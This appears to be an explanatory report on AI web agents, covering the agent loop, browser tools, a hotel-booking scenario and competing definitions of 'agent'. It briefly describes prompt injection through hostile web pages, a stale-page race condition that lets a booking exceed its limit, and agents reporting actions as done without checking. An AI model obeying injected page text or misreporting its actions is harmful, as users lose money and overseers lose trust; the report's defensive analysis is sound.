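# Defining AI agents that act on the web, and the safety gaps a definition must cover

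## How an AI system acts on the web

Web agents are AI systems that read websites and act on them for a person. They compare prices, fill in forms, buy things and send messages. They are a type of AI agent, which broadly means an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal, though developers, researchers and governments disagree about exactly what qualifies. Nearly all current web agents are built around a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

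The products are recent. According to Vardanyan's *Building Browser Agents* (2025), Anthropic released tools for controlling a desktop and a browser in October 2024, Perplexity announced its AI browser Comet in July 2025, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas in October 2025. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey by researchers affiliated with MIT and the University of Cambridge, covers 30 agents: 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 systems for businesses.

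An AI system asked to find and book a refundable hotel room for under $200 has to read prices and cancellation terms, choose between rooms, and then make a booking that costs money.

### The parts of a web agent

A language model on its own produces text, which can be an answer for the user or a structured request for an action, such as clicking a particular button. The software around the model, called the scaffolding, carries out these requests. It also runs the model repeatedly and passes it information. The functions the model can request are its tools. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* comes with 27 of them switched on, including ones for loading an address, clicking, typing and taking a screenshot. Four more stay off unless a developer enables them, including one that uploads files and one that runs code inside the page.

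*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) adds memory to the list and, for many systems, guardrails, which are checks that the developer writes and the agent applies to its own behaviour. The last two parts are the connection to a website, through a browser or a programming interface, and the accounts the agent can use there.

The action space of a system is everything it can do with its combined tools, accounts and permissions, so a list of tools alone does not describe it. A click on "Book now" may lead to a sign-in page in a fresh browser, but may buy the room in a browser where the user has already signed in and stored a card. The login is in the browser, outside the model, and OpenAI's guide to computer use warns developers that continuing a conversation with the model does not restore a browser session or a login. Product design can also change the action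 space without changing the model. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop app for delegating tasks, used to reach the web through an extension in the user's own browser. According to Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork*, the app now opens a separate browser, which shares nothing from the user's own browser unless the user chooses to share it.

### The loop, step by step

The model and the scaffolding take turns. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* uses the name "agent loop" for the repeated exchange in which the model requests actions and the software returns their results, without new input from the user. For the hotel task it runs roughly like this:

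1. The scaffolding sends the model the user's request, any standing instructions from the developer, and a description of each tool.
2. The model requests a hotel site and asks to read the page. The scaffolding loads it and returns its contents in some usable form, for instance a list in which every link, text box and button has a reference number.
3. The model selects an action, such as typing the name of a city into text box 3.
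4. The scaffolding performs the action in the browser.
5. The scaffolding returns the result, which may be a new page, a screenshot or an error message, and the model selects the next action.

The loop normally ends when the model outputs a reply to the user with no further actions. That might never happen, so developers set limits. Anthropic's sample code stops after ten rounds by default, and OpenAI's after twenty. In Google's documented version, the loop can also end because a safety check blocks an action or the user refuses to confirm one.

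Nobody writes a web agent's steps in advance. Kaptein and colleagues point out that the same agent can take different paths on different runs of the same task, and they report paths ranging from a handful of steps to thousands. One successful test booking is therefore weak evidence that the next one will succeed.

A single step can also contain several actions. Anthropic's tools let the model request more than one action in a reply, such as a click, some typing and a press of the Enter key, and the scaffolding runs them in order until one fails. One reply could therefore tick the box for a hotel's terms and press the payment button. Because a reply can complete a whole multistep operation, Anthropic tells developers who want a person to confirm consequential actions to put the check before each action. It also warns that Claude sometimes proceeds as if an action had worked without looking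 at the result. OpenAI likewise advises developers to verify the actual outcome instead of relying on the model's final answer, so if the model reports that a room is booked, a person or a piece of software still has to check the booking.

Then there is the delay between steps 2 and 4. The model needs seconds, sometimes longer, to process a page, and the page does not stand still. A room at $189 when the scaffolding captured the page may cost $215 when the click arrives. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, treat this as a security weakness and define it precisely. Let $s_c$ be the state of the page when the agent reads it and $s_u$ its state when the action lands, and let $\mathrm{Bind}(a, s)$ be the element or value that action $a$ refers to in state $s$. The weakness occurs when

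$$s_c \neq s_u \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Bind}(a, s_c) \neq \mathrm{Bind}(a, s_u).$$

In the hotel case, the button stays the same but the price changes after the agent reads the page, so a booking that was within the spending limit exceeds it at payment. Jiang and colleagues tested ten popular open-source agents on synthetic and real websites and found that the problem was widespread. Their fix monitors the page while the model works and cancels the action if anything relevant has changed. This shortens the gap between checking the page and acting from seconds to about a hundred milliseconds, which reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

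### What the model remembers

Between steps, the model has only what the scaffolding gives it. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes a test environment in which a text-based agent receives the instruction, its last action and any error, the current address, and a list of the visible elements it can click. The agents in *Back to Basics* (2026) also get a screenshot, the open tabs, the scroll position, a step counter and a memory of earlier steps.

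Limited space restricts how much an agent can keep from the pages it visits. Vardanyan, whose company sells a browser agent, calculates that if one page takes up 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), keeping every page over twenty actions takes more than 200,000. His system keeps only the latest page and has the model write a short note with each action. It holds the last 40 to 50 steps in detail and summarises or drops the rest. An agent of this design that compares rooms in three tabs no longer has the first page when it opens the second. If its note on the first room recorded the price but not the cancellation deadline, the agent cannot tell from its notes whether that room meets the user's request for a refundable one.

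### Routes to the web

Agents reach websites by several routes, and the route determines what the model receives.

The lightest way for an AI system to act on the web is search. OpenAI's search tool for developers supports three actions: running a query, opening a page and finding text within a page. The developer can choose between live pages and stored copies, though a stored copy of a hotel's rates may be out of date. Page fetching retrieves a page from a known address. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, as documented for the Claude 4.6 models, returns the text of a page or PDF, possibly from a stored copy. To limit leaks of private data, it opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation. It does not support pages that are assembled after loading by JavaScript, the web's scripting language. On a booking site that loads its rates this way, the model would get the hotel's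 description but not the price.

An application programming interface (API) is a channel that a site operator builds for programs instead of people. Through an API, the model gets labelled data, such as a price, a currency and a cancellation deadline, rather than a page, and it can request only the operations that the operator has chosen to offer. Many sites offer no API to outside agents, so those agents have to use the pages built for people.

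Browser control works on that page, and developers have to decide how to represent it. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, sort web agents by this choice:

- Some agents read the page's underlying structure, the HTML code or the element tree that the browser builds from it (the DOM). This can include text that is off-screen or hidden from a human visitor.
- Some read the accessibility tree, a simplified outline that browsers maintain for screen readers, with the role and label of each element.
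- Some look at screenshots and click by position, so they have to scroll to find what lies further down.

Vardanyan shows a single form field that takes more than 100 lines of HTML but only two entries in the accessibility tree. The tree depends on site operators labelling their buttons properly, though, and many do not. Screenshots avoid that dependence, but small controls can be difficult for agents that use them. In October 2025 Vardanyan watched ChatGPT Atlas spend several minutes on a calendar, the kind of control needed to book a hotel, whose date cells were 24 pixels wide. Models have improved a good deal since, so the example is better evidence of where the difficulty lies than of how often agents fail today. Vardanyan prefers to use the tree by default and screenshots for whatever it omits. He also favours this approach for safety, because scaffolding that has an element's label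 can block unconfirmed clicks on anything marked "delete", whereas a pair of coordinates gives it little to check.

The same method can be used beyond the browser to control a whole computer. With Anthropic's computer use tool, the model works from screenshots and screen coordinates and can operate any application on the machine, including file managers and office software. Anthropic recommends the browser tool for tasks that stay inside web pages. OpenAI also lets the model write a short script that operates the browser or desktop, and recommends this approach for GPT-6 Astra. One script can contain many clicks, with loops and conditions.

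### Four systems for one task

These parts combine into very different systems. Four hypothetical ones, all given the hotel task, cover most of the range.

| System | What it does | Route and accounts | What it can change | When a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Searches once and answers with some hotels | Search, no account | Nothing | After reading the answer |
| B | Reads many pages and writes a report | Search and page fetching, no account | Nothing | After reading the report |
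| C | Picks a room, fills in the form, asks before paying | The user's logged-in browser | Whatever the user's accounts allow | Just before payment |
| D | Starts from a calendar entry and books without asking | Browser or API, with a stored login and card | Bookings and payments | Only when setting the system up |

All four could run on the same model, and each has counterparts in real products. OpenAI's search guide distinguishes a quick lookup, which is close to A, from research across several sources, which is close to B, and suggests running the longer jobs in the background. B and D can therefore both work unattended, but only D spends money while nobody is watching. Digital Commerce 360 (2026), reporting on the AI Agent Index, notes that incoming emails or database changes often trigger business agents automatically. A calendar entry that starts a hotel booking works the same way on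 a smaller scale.

C follows OpenAI's advice to keep users in control of purchases, but it asks only one question, about payment, after it has already typed the guest's name and telephone number into the hotel's form. OpenAI's guide counts typing sensitive information into a form as sending it, and lists data transmission alongside purchases among the actions users should control.

### The parties

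Five kinds of people and organisations have a stake in what these systems do. The developer builds the agent, the deployer offers it to others, the user gives it the task, and the site operator runs the website it visits. Third parties are those the agent affects even though they never chose to deal with it. For the hotel task, they might include a travelling companion whose details go into the form, or a small hotel that receives its bookings through a large travel site.

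A company can hold several of these roles or share one with other companies. Kang and colleagues ran three open-source agent frameworks on an OpenAI model, so the scaffolding and the model came from different sources. With Anthropic's browser tool, Anthropic supplies the model and the tool definitions, while the customer's application operates the browser. Websites receive the network identity of whoever runs that browser. Anthropic asks the customer to inform end users of the risks and obtain their consent, but this does nothing for the travelling companion. The AI Agent Index concludes that this division of labour makes it less clear who is accountable when an agent causes harm.

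### Why the definition matters

A safety test, law or developer's internal policy that covers "AI agents" has to specify which systems like these four count as agents. The AI Agent Index had to do this to decide which products to study. Its *Further Details* page lists four conditions for agency, all required: minimal human oversight, planning with at least three tool calls that the system makes by itself, the ability to change its environment, and versatility across related tasks. System A fails because it makes too few calls. B makes plenty of calls but changes nothing, so on a plain reading it fails too. C can certainly change things, but the criteria do not specify how many confirmations are compatible with "minimal" oversight. D easily meets the first three conditions, but if a company had built it for its own staff to use only for hotels, it would still be excluded, because the Index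 covers only general-purpose products that the public can use.

Those limits are sensible for a survey of prominent products, but they would be a poor scope for a safety policy. B reads dozens of pages written by strangers, and any of them could contain a prompt injection, which is text that an agent treats as an instruction. If a developer used the Index's criteria to decide which systems need protection from hostile pages, B would get no protection.

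## What definitions of an AI agent require

Computer scientists disagreed about the word "agent" long before anyone built one on a language model. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, traces its use in AI back to a 1973 paper and finds no consensus since. In 1995 Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings tried to bring some order by separating a weak notion of agency from a stronger one. On the weak notion, as Bent summarises it, an agent:

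- operates autonomously
- interacts with other agents
- perceives its environment and responds to it in good time
- takes the initiative in pursuing its goals

The stronger notion adds qualities people normally attribute to each other, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. Wooldridge and Jennings also warned that "agent" might become a "noise term" unless researchers discussed what it meant.

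A textbook of the same year, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, required much less. It defined an agent as anything that one can view as sensing its environment and acting on it, which includes a thermostat. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) quote this definition and six others in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, and find some autonomy, some effect on an environment and some kind of goal in all seven. The modern dispute is about how much of each a system needs, and whether a definition should require anything else.

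### Agency by degrees

One way around the dispute is to ask how agentic a system is instead of whether it is an agent. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, took this route. They name four characteristics that go with increasing agency, especially in combination:

- **Underspecification:** how far the system can reach a goal without concrete instructions on how to do it.
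- **Directness of impact:** how far its actions affect the world without a person stepping in between.
- **Goal-directedness:** how far it behaves as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- **Long-term planning:** how far its decisions depend on one another over time, or involve predictions about the distant future.

A request for a refundable room under $200 does not include a website or hotel, so it is underspecified for all four hypothetical systems. The systems differ in directness of impact. System B's research report has no effect until someone reads and acts on it, whereas system D's payment goes through immediately.

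In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper OpenAI published the same year, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues saw no clear line between "agents" and systems such as GPT-4. They measure "agenticness", or how well a system can adapt in pursuit of difficult goals, in complicated settings and with little supervision. Agenticness also has four parts. Goal complexity covers how hard the goal would be for a person and how wide a range of goals the system can handle. Environmental complexity rises when the work crosses several domains, involves several parties, takes a long time or needs many tools. Adaptability is how well the system copes with the unexpected, and independent execution is how reliably it works without human help.

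These four parts do not include impact. B could score higher than D if B searches dozens of unfamiliar sites by itself and D only books rooms from one hotel chain. A developer who used this measure to decide which system needs more protection could therefore prioritize the wrong one, at least where money is concerned.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do include impact. Their four dimensions are autonomy, efficacy (the power to affect an environment), goal complexity and generality, each with levels from 0 to 5. They apply these to four real systems:

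| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, text only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The profiles don't provide an overall ranking. The car has more autonomy and efficacy than Claude but handles a narrower range of tasks, and the scheme has no rule for weighing these differences. A profile also describes a whole system, including its tools and setting. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that the same model can have a very different profile once a developer changes either of these, so it makes little sense to ask whether a model is an agent without asking what it is connected to.

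Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy score combines how much a system can change with how consequential its environment is. An environment can be simulated, mediated (the system affects the real world only through people) or physical (the system handles tangible objects). Web agents don't fit these categories well. When D pays for a room, it doesn't go through a person, but it doesn't handle a physical object either. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have to describe Claude with tools as acting mainly in a mediated environment while also being able to shape the world more directly, and those more direct effects are the ones that matter for a browser agent with a stored card.

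Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also disagree with Shavit and colleagues' OpenAI white paper about generality. Shavit and colleagues treat it as distinct from agenticness, although their "goal complexity" partly measures the range of goals a system can achieve. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count generality as one of the four properties that constitute agency. On their account, a version of D that books only hotels is less of an agent than a general assistant, even if both spend money in the same way.

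These accounts all measure a system's capabilities, but Bent cites one proposal that also covers its authority. In 2024 the GLIA Foundation, a nonprofit, paired OpenAI's measure with "agentiality", the degree to which a system has actual authority to represent its user. Systems C and D could have identical access to the same account and card, but D has permission to pay, while C needs the user's approval first.

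### Degrees with a minimum

Bent wants both a scale and an entry requirement. To count as an agent at all, a system has to meet three conditions:

- **Environmental impact:** it can take actions that change its environment in a meaningful, lasting and observable way.
- **Goal-directed behaviour:** it pursues objectives through several steps of planning and execution, and adapts to the environment as it goes.
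- **State awareness:** it keeps and updates some representation of its environment, which persists between interactions and influences its decisions.

Simple chatbots don't qualify as agents because they change nothing and typically keep no lasting record of the state of the world. A robot vacuum cleaner does qualify, since it moves through a room, follows a cleaning plan and remembers the map. Bent calls language models with tools an edge case. Whether they qualify depends on what the tools do and how the developer has connected them.

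Systems that pass then get a rating of threshold, intermediate or advanced on each of five dimensions. Bent describes a hypothetical personal assistant that makes travel plans, remembers preferences and asks its user to confirm significant decisions. He rates it intermediate on every dimension except learning, where it only reaches the threshold. The assistant closely resembles system C.

The minimum is hard to apply consistently. Bent rules out older expert systems, which answer from a fixed store of rules, partly because they cannot learn. But learning is not one of the three conditions, and the vacuum cleaner cannot learn either.

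A year later, Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, developed the five dimensions into a catalogue of tests. They define them as follows:

- Environmental interaction is the system's understanding of its environment and its impact on it.
- Learning and adaptation is its ability to improve its performance and change its behaviour.
- Autonomy is its capacity to work without outside guidance.
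- Goal-directed behaviour is its ability to form, understand and achieve objectives.
- Temporal coherence is its ability to stay logically consistent across memory, context and intent. A booking agent needs this to remember on the payment page that the room had to be refundable.

Each dimension has components with their own metrics. For tool use, one of the metrics in the catalogue is the Tool Dexterity Index, which AlShikh and colleagues proposed in 2025:

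$$\mathrm{TDI} = \frac{\sum \text{tool use scores}}{\text{total opportunities to use tools}}$$

The agent scores +1 each time it makes the best use of a tool, −1 when it misuses one and −0.5 when it overlooks a better one. An agent that makes seven good choices, two misuses and one oversight in ten opportunities scores (7 − 2 − 0.5) / 10 = 0.45. This score allows two agents to be compared, which is the purpose of the catalogue. However, it measures skill, so a pointless search and a payment for the wrong room each count as one misuse.

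### What developers mean by the word

Companies that sell agents use much shorter definitions. Lassiter and Bent quote two of them. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic defines them as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage" and keep control over how they carry out a task.

OpenAI's definition is about the result. The system must complete a task independently and for the user, but how it works inside doesn't matter. Anthropic's definition is about who decides the steps, and has no condition about the result or about effects on the outside world. LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, has a definition similar to Anthropic's. According to Bent, it defines an agent as a system that uses a language model to decide an application's control flow, meaning the order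 in which its steps run.

The two definitions classify some ordinary systems differently. Suppose a travel company's engineers fix every step of a booking in ordinary code and use a language model only to fill in the guest's details. The program fits OpenAI's definition because it books rooms for customers without help, but it doesn't fit Anthropic's because the code directs the process. System C fits Anthropic's definition because its model chooses every step, which is all that definition requires. Whether it fits OpenAI's is debatable, because it cannot pay until the user agrees and so may not accomplish the task "independently".

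OpenAI's position has also shifted. In 2023, Shavit and colleagues preferred the term "agentic systems" because they considered agenticness a property rather than a category, but OpenAI's current wording describes a category.

### Official definitions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began collecting advice on agent security in January 2026. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes AI agent systems as capable of "planning and taking autonomous actions that impact real-world systems or environments". They consist of at least one generative AI model and scaffolding that gives the model tools for "a range of discretionary actions". Like Anthropic's wording, "discretionary" excludes software that can only follow a fixed script. The request adds that these systems can run with little or no human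 oversight, but does not make this a condition. It lists human approval of consequential actions as a possible security control, so asking before paying does not disqualify a system like C.

The request then narrows its scope to systems that can make "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself". It excludes chatbots and systems that retrieve documents to help a model answer, unless they are set up to act autonomously or information about them bears directly on the security of agents. One of the main risks the request lists is hostile content in the data a model reads, which a system can encounter even if it can't change anything.

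Since an executive order in September 2026, US federal agencies have used "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The official phrase "SI agent" refers to AI agents, including ones that exist today. It can mislead readers because researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far more capable than people.

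*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance that NIST wrote with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, defines an SI agent as a system that can interact with its surroundings, take in information and "autonomously execute actions" towards a goal that someone has set. It repeats January's sentence about a generative model and scaffolding almost word for word, but the sentence now describes what such systems "typically" consist of.

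The agencies' October definition drops two of January's conditions, planning and impact on real-world systems, along with the requirement of persistent outside changes. System B fits the new definition because it opens pages, takes in information and selects its next step in pursuit of a goal, although it fell outside the scope in January. The agencies do not necessarily expect every research assistant to follow the guidance, which is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The definition also has to support the term "SI control incident", which covers significant actions that nobody instructed an agent to take.

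Singapore published a governance framework for agentic AI on 22 January 2026. Raji and Bashir (2026) found no other formal framework devoted to the subject. In *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, they quote its definition of agentic AI: "systems that can plan across multiple steps to achieve specified objectives, using AI agents". This definition is circular unless "AI agent" is defined separately, and the framework acknowledges that there is no consensus on what an AI agent is. Instead, it lists features that agents usually have, which are some independent planning and action over several steps towards a goal the user has set. Its examples of action are searching the web and creating files, so searching counts as acting under Singapore's framework, whereas NIST in January required an agent to change something.

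### How the AI Agent Index turns a definition into a test

None of these wordings tells a reader how to sort a list of real products. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, had to do exactly that. They decline to offer a definition of their own. Instead they combine conditions from Chan and colleagues, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, and a scale of autonomy by Feng and colleagues, and give some of them a practical test. The result is the four required conditions already mentioned, which the paper spells out more fully:

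- **Autonomy.** It makes consequential decisions without continuous input from the user, though it may still depend on the user for critical ones. This corresponds to at least L2 of the five levels of Feng and colleagues, at which user and agent plan and carry out the work together.
- **Goal complexity.** It breaks a high-level objective into smaller goals. In practice, this is the test of at least three autonomous tool calls, which the system has to manage reliably and without step-by-step instructions.
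- **Environmental interaction.** It causes substantial changes through its tools. In practice, it can choose its tools and has write access to a computer, meaning that it can alter things there as well as read them.
- **Generality.** It copes with vague instructions and adapts to new tasks, so a system with a single narrow function fails.

The autonomy condition allows system C to rely on its user for one critical decision, the payment. The word "minimal" in the Index's summary of its criteria had left this unclear.

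The Index includes an agent only if the product or its developer is prominent, for example through a valuation of at least $1 billion or at least 10,000 searches. The product must also be public, general-purpose and usable without engineering skills. A system's absence from the Index is therefore poor evidence that it isn't an agent. GitHub Copilot, for instance, is missing because it only helps with code.

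Staufer and colleagues used language models to search for candidate agents, then narrowed the 95 they found to 30. For each agent, they filled in 45 fields covering the product, the company behind it, its technical capabilities, autonomy and control, its interactions with other systems, and safety. They used only information that was public by 31 December 2025. Seven of them filled in the entries, each handling particular kinds of field rather than particular products, and at least one other annotator reviewed every entry. They gave the companies four weeks to send corrections, and 4 of the 30 sent substantive comments. They did not test the agents, so if a developer's documents describe a capability that works badly in practice, the Index would probably still record it.

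The first edition of *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) listed 67 systems that were available in 2024. It used the four characteristics of Chan and colleagues and excluded systems without meaningfully more agency than ChatGPT-4o, which could already search the web and summarise what it found. This comparison is easy to understand, but the threshold changes whenever the product does. The second edition's test a year later, based on three tool calls and write access, is more stable. Because the test changed, the two totals are not comparable. The number fell from 67 to 30 while the market was growing, partly because the second edition was meant to cover fewer systems in more depth.

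### Eight definitions, four systems

The table applies the plain wording of eight definitions to the four hypothetical systems. For Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, it uses their two minimum conditions, that an agent has a goal and can influence an environment.

| Definition | A: one search | B: research report | C: asks before paying | D: books unattended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's current wording | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes |
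| Anthropic's wording | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, minimum | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bent, minimum | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| NIST, January scope | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Singapore's framework | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NIST, NSA and CISA, "SI agents" | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Staufer and colleagues, agency criteria | No | No | Yes | If it can do other tasks |

A fails most of the definitions because it takes only one action before answering. The exception is Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definition. They gave text-only ChatGPT-3.5 an efficacy score of 2 because its answers influence the people who read them, and A's list of hotels does the same. Such a low minimum excludes almost no AI products. Under the October definition, A interacts with an environment and carries out an action, but a single search is barely the "range of discretionary actions" that the agencies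 describe as typical.

The definitions differ most on B. Its model determines what to read and when to stop, which is enough to make B an agent under the definitions from Anthropic, Singapore and the US agencies in October. The definitions from Bent, NIST in January and the Index all require a change in the outside world, and B makes none. Whether reading a page should count as acting on it is as much a technical question as a verbal one, because fetching a page also sends data to the site. OpenAI's wording raises a different problem, because the result depends on how the task is defined. A and B both complete the task if it is only to find a room, but neither completes it if it is to book one.

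C is difficult to apply because it is unclear how much a person can decide before a system stops being independent. Most of the definitions allow a person to confirm at the end. OpenAI's makes no such allowance, which is odd because OpenAI advises developers to keep users in control of purchases.

D meets almost every definition. It would fail the Index's definition if it could only book hotels, and this seems the table's hardest result to defend on safety grounds, because a narrow system can still empty a bank account. C and D could also fail Bent's condition of state awareness, depending on what "between interactions" means. If it means between pages, their notes are enough, but if it means between tasks, an agent that starts afresh each time would fail. The table uses the first, more generous reading.

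The table leaves out the definitions from Chan and colleagues and OpenAI's white paper because they don't sort systems into agents and non-agents. Their criteria could be used to rank the four systems, but the order would depend on the criterion, since B may plan further ahead than D while D has more direct effects.

### Whether to draw a line

One argument for a threshold is that developers need to know whether a law applies to them. If a law requires developers of AI agents to run a test or keep a record, calling a system an agent "to some extent" does not settle whether its developer must comply. Researchers need a threshold too. Bent describes two papers from one conference that are both centrally about "agents". One connects several language models to make medical decisions, and the other trains systems to play games such as hide and seek. Without a threshold, a benchmark for "agents"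 might cover either, both or neither, and other researchers cannot tell what a good score means.

The usual objection is that any line is arbitrary. Andrew Ng, a well-known AI researcher whom Bent quotes, sees a "gray zone" between prompting a model once and an autonomous system that plans and works through many steps. A system that makes three tool calls may not differ in any important way from one that makes two. Developers could also design around a fixed line. OpenAI's documentation, for example, describes how a model can write one script that contains many clicks, so a whole booking could take place within a single tool call. A developer could limit a product to two calls, put a script in each and stay below the Index's threshold without making the product less capable.

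Staufer and colleagues can partly answer this. They judge a system by what it can do, not by how many calls it made on a given run, so combining the steps of one booking would not be enough to keep it out of the Index. They also require write access, which is harder to disguise. A company gains no legal advantage from being left out of the Index, but it would have a much stronger incentive to avoid the definition if a legislator copied the same numbers into a statute.

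Those who treat agency as a matter of degree argue that a single cutoff treats very different systems alike. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that uniform standards would create needless barriers for some agents and dangerous gaps in the oversight of others. They would match safeguards to an agent's level instead. A tightly restricted system would get periodic review, and a highly autonomous one would get continuous monitoring and a means of overriding it.

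With a scale, someone still has to decide at which level monitoring starts, and a developer can still design a product to stay just below it. Setting a separate threshold for each safeguard is an improvement, because a mistake about one no longer determines whether the others apply, but it creates more borderline cases to argue about. Measurement is also difficult. Bent admits that the field still lacks reliable numerical measures for deciding when a system passes a threshold, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present their efficacy scores as rough guides that need further work.

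Bent's combination of a minimum and a scale is a reasonable compromise for research papers. Some researchers want to keep the word "agent" broad to avoid discouraging new ideas, but Bent replies that the confusion already does more harm than the flexibility does good. Bent answers the objection that five dimensions oversimplify by arguing that they simplify less than a yes or no, and that others can add more. Bent also accepts that nobody can impose terminology on a whole field, and hopes that people will adopt it because it is useful. That may work for scientists, who benefit when others can reproduce their results. It is less convincing for companies, which can benefit from calling a product an agent whether or not it qualifies.

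Shavit and colleagues thought that many or all of their recommended safety practices would apply under a variety of definitions. For developers, this is probably the most useful point in the dispute. For example, a requirement to confirm payments can apply to any system that can pay, so it would cover C, D and the scripted booking program whether or not they are agents. A general label is useful for identifying which systems deserve a closer look, but it is a poor way to decide what protection each one needs.

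### What the label tells users

Users see the word too, often in advertising. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, distinguish products that companies market as agents from products that are "operationally agentic". The latter have at least some of these properties:

- the user and the system divide up who decides what, and when
- the system acts in an environment instead of only producing text
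- it works through several steps, alternating between reasoning and action
- the user can supervise it, intervene and recover from mistakes

Shome and colleagues collected 102 consumer products sold as agents and sorted their advertised uses into operating other software, creating things such as slides or websites, and providing research or advice. Some products were borderline, including those that mainly make recommendations. The researchers recorded what the marketing claimed and did not check whether each product had the four properties, so the survey shows how broadly companies use the word "agent" but not how many misuse it.

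The researchers then watched 31 people use two products that did qualify: Operator, an OpenAI agent that has since become part of ChatGPT Agent, and Manus, which can also control a computer. Most participants used chatbots often, but none had used an agent before. Each had an hour to attempt two of three tasks: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal development. The researchers had checked beforehand that the tasks were easy enough.

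Participants generally managed the tasks, but many did not know what the agent could do or how much it would do once they pressed Enter. This led to what Shome and colleagues call "prompt gambling," in which people hesitated over their first instruction because they feared it would set off a lot of unnecessary work. Some asked for only the first step of a larger job, planning to continue from there, but the agent treated that step as the whole job. One participant complained that the agent never asked about hotel room preferences, such as one bed or two.

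Users were particularly confused about control. When Operator needed someone to sign in to Google Slides, it asked the user to take over. One user thought it was asking them to make the slides and objected, "you're throwing the job back at me". Fourteen of the 31 users ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent. Operator generally froze without an error message when this happened, and many users did not notice that anything had gone wrong.

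Users still liked the products, so people can evidently be satisfied with a system without understanding what it is doing. On a standard usability questionnaire with a maximum score of 100, Operator averaged 88.8 for holiday planning and Manus averaged 90.6 for slides. The researchers suggest that novelty may explain part of these high scores.

These results do not quite show that unclear definitions affect users' expectations and trust, although Lassiter and Bent cite them as support for that view. Shome and colleagues did not vary how they described the products, so they cannot separate the effect of the word "agent" from the effect of a confusing interface. They also had no comparison group using a chatbot, and they do not claim that chatbot users avoid the same problems. A direct test would give two groups the same product under different descriptions and compare what each group expects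 it to do.

Their evidence does support the narrower conclusion that calling a product an agent did not give these users the information they needed about what it would do without asking, when it would need them, and how to stop it. Shome and colleagues point out that after an unclear request to a chatbot, the user may have to send another message, while the same request to an agent can start a long series of actions, some of them irreversible, before the user realises that it has misunderstood.

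## Tool use and the step from reading to acting

What a web agent can do is separate from how much it does before a person has a say. System C can fill in a hotel's form and pay for a room, but it has to stop and wait for its user to agree before it pays. System B may work for an hour with nobody watching, even though it can only read pages and write about them.

### Tools and autonomy

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) distinguishes an agent's action space from its autonomy. An agent's tools determine its action space, while its autonomy, or how far it can complete tasks without outside direction, depends on its configuration. Alexa and Siri seek the user's input for most steps. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can carry out many steps from a single prompt, and one of its modes skips requests for permission. Switching to that mode gives the agent more autonomy but no new tools.

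*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar separation in the defences of six open-source agents. The three coding agents could edit files and run commands on the user's computer, and all asked for approval of at least some sensitive operations. The three web agents had no approval step, although they could fill in forms and handle passwords.

Tools and autonomy affect each other. A rule such as "ask before every call" gives the user close control when each call is one click, but much less when the tool runs code, because one approved call can then complete a whole booking.

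Several tools can also give an agent access to the same resource. In Stein's example, ChatGPT could reach a user's Google Drive files through a dedicated Drive tool, through a browser with the user's Google login, or by running code that has an access token. Removing the Drive tool would leave the other two routes open.

Some researchers treat tool use as part of agency. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on AI openness and safety, lists it among the design features that make a system more agentic, and gives web search as an example. On this view, system A is more agentic than a plain chatbot because it can search once. This usage is consistent, but "more agentic" could then mean either that a system has access to more things or that it needs less supervision. A developer would address the first by removing permissions and the second by adding approvals.

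### What 177,000 tools can do

Stein's paper mainly surveys the tools that developers have published for agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard released in November 2024 for connecting AI systems to outside services. To let agents use a service, a developer writes a small program called an MCP server, which offers one or more tools and describes what each does and what inputs it needs. The agent's scaffolding passes these descriptions to the model and forwards the model's calls to the server. A hotel chain's server might offer one tool for searching rooms, another for reading cancellation terms and a third for booking.

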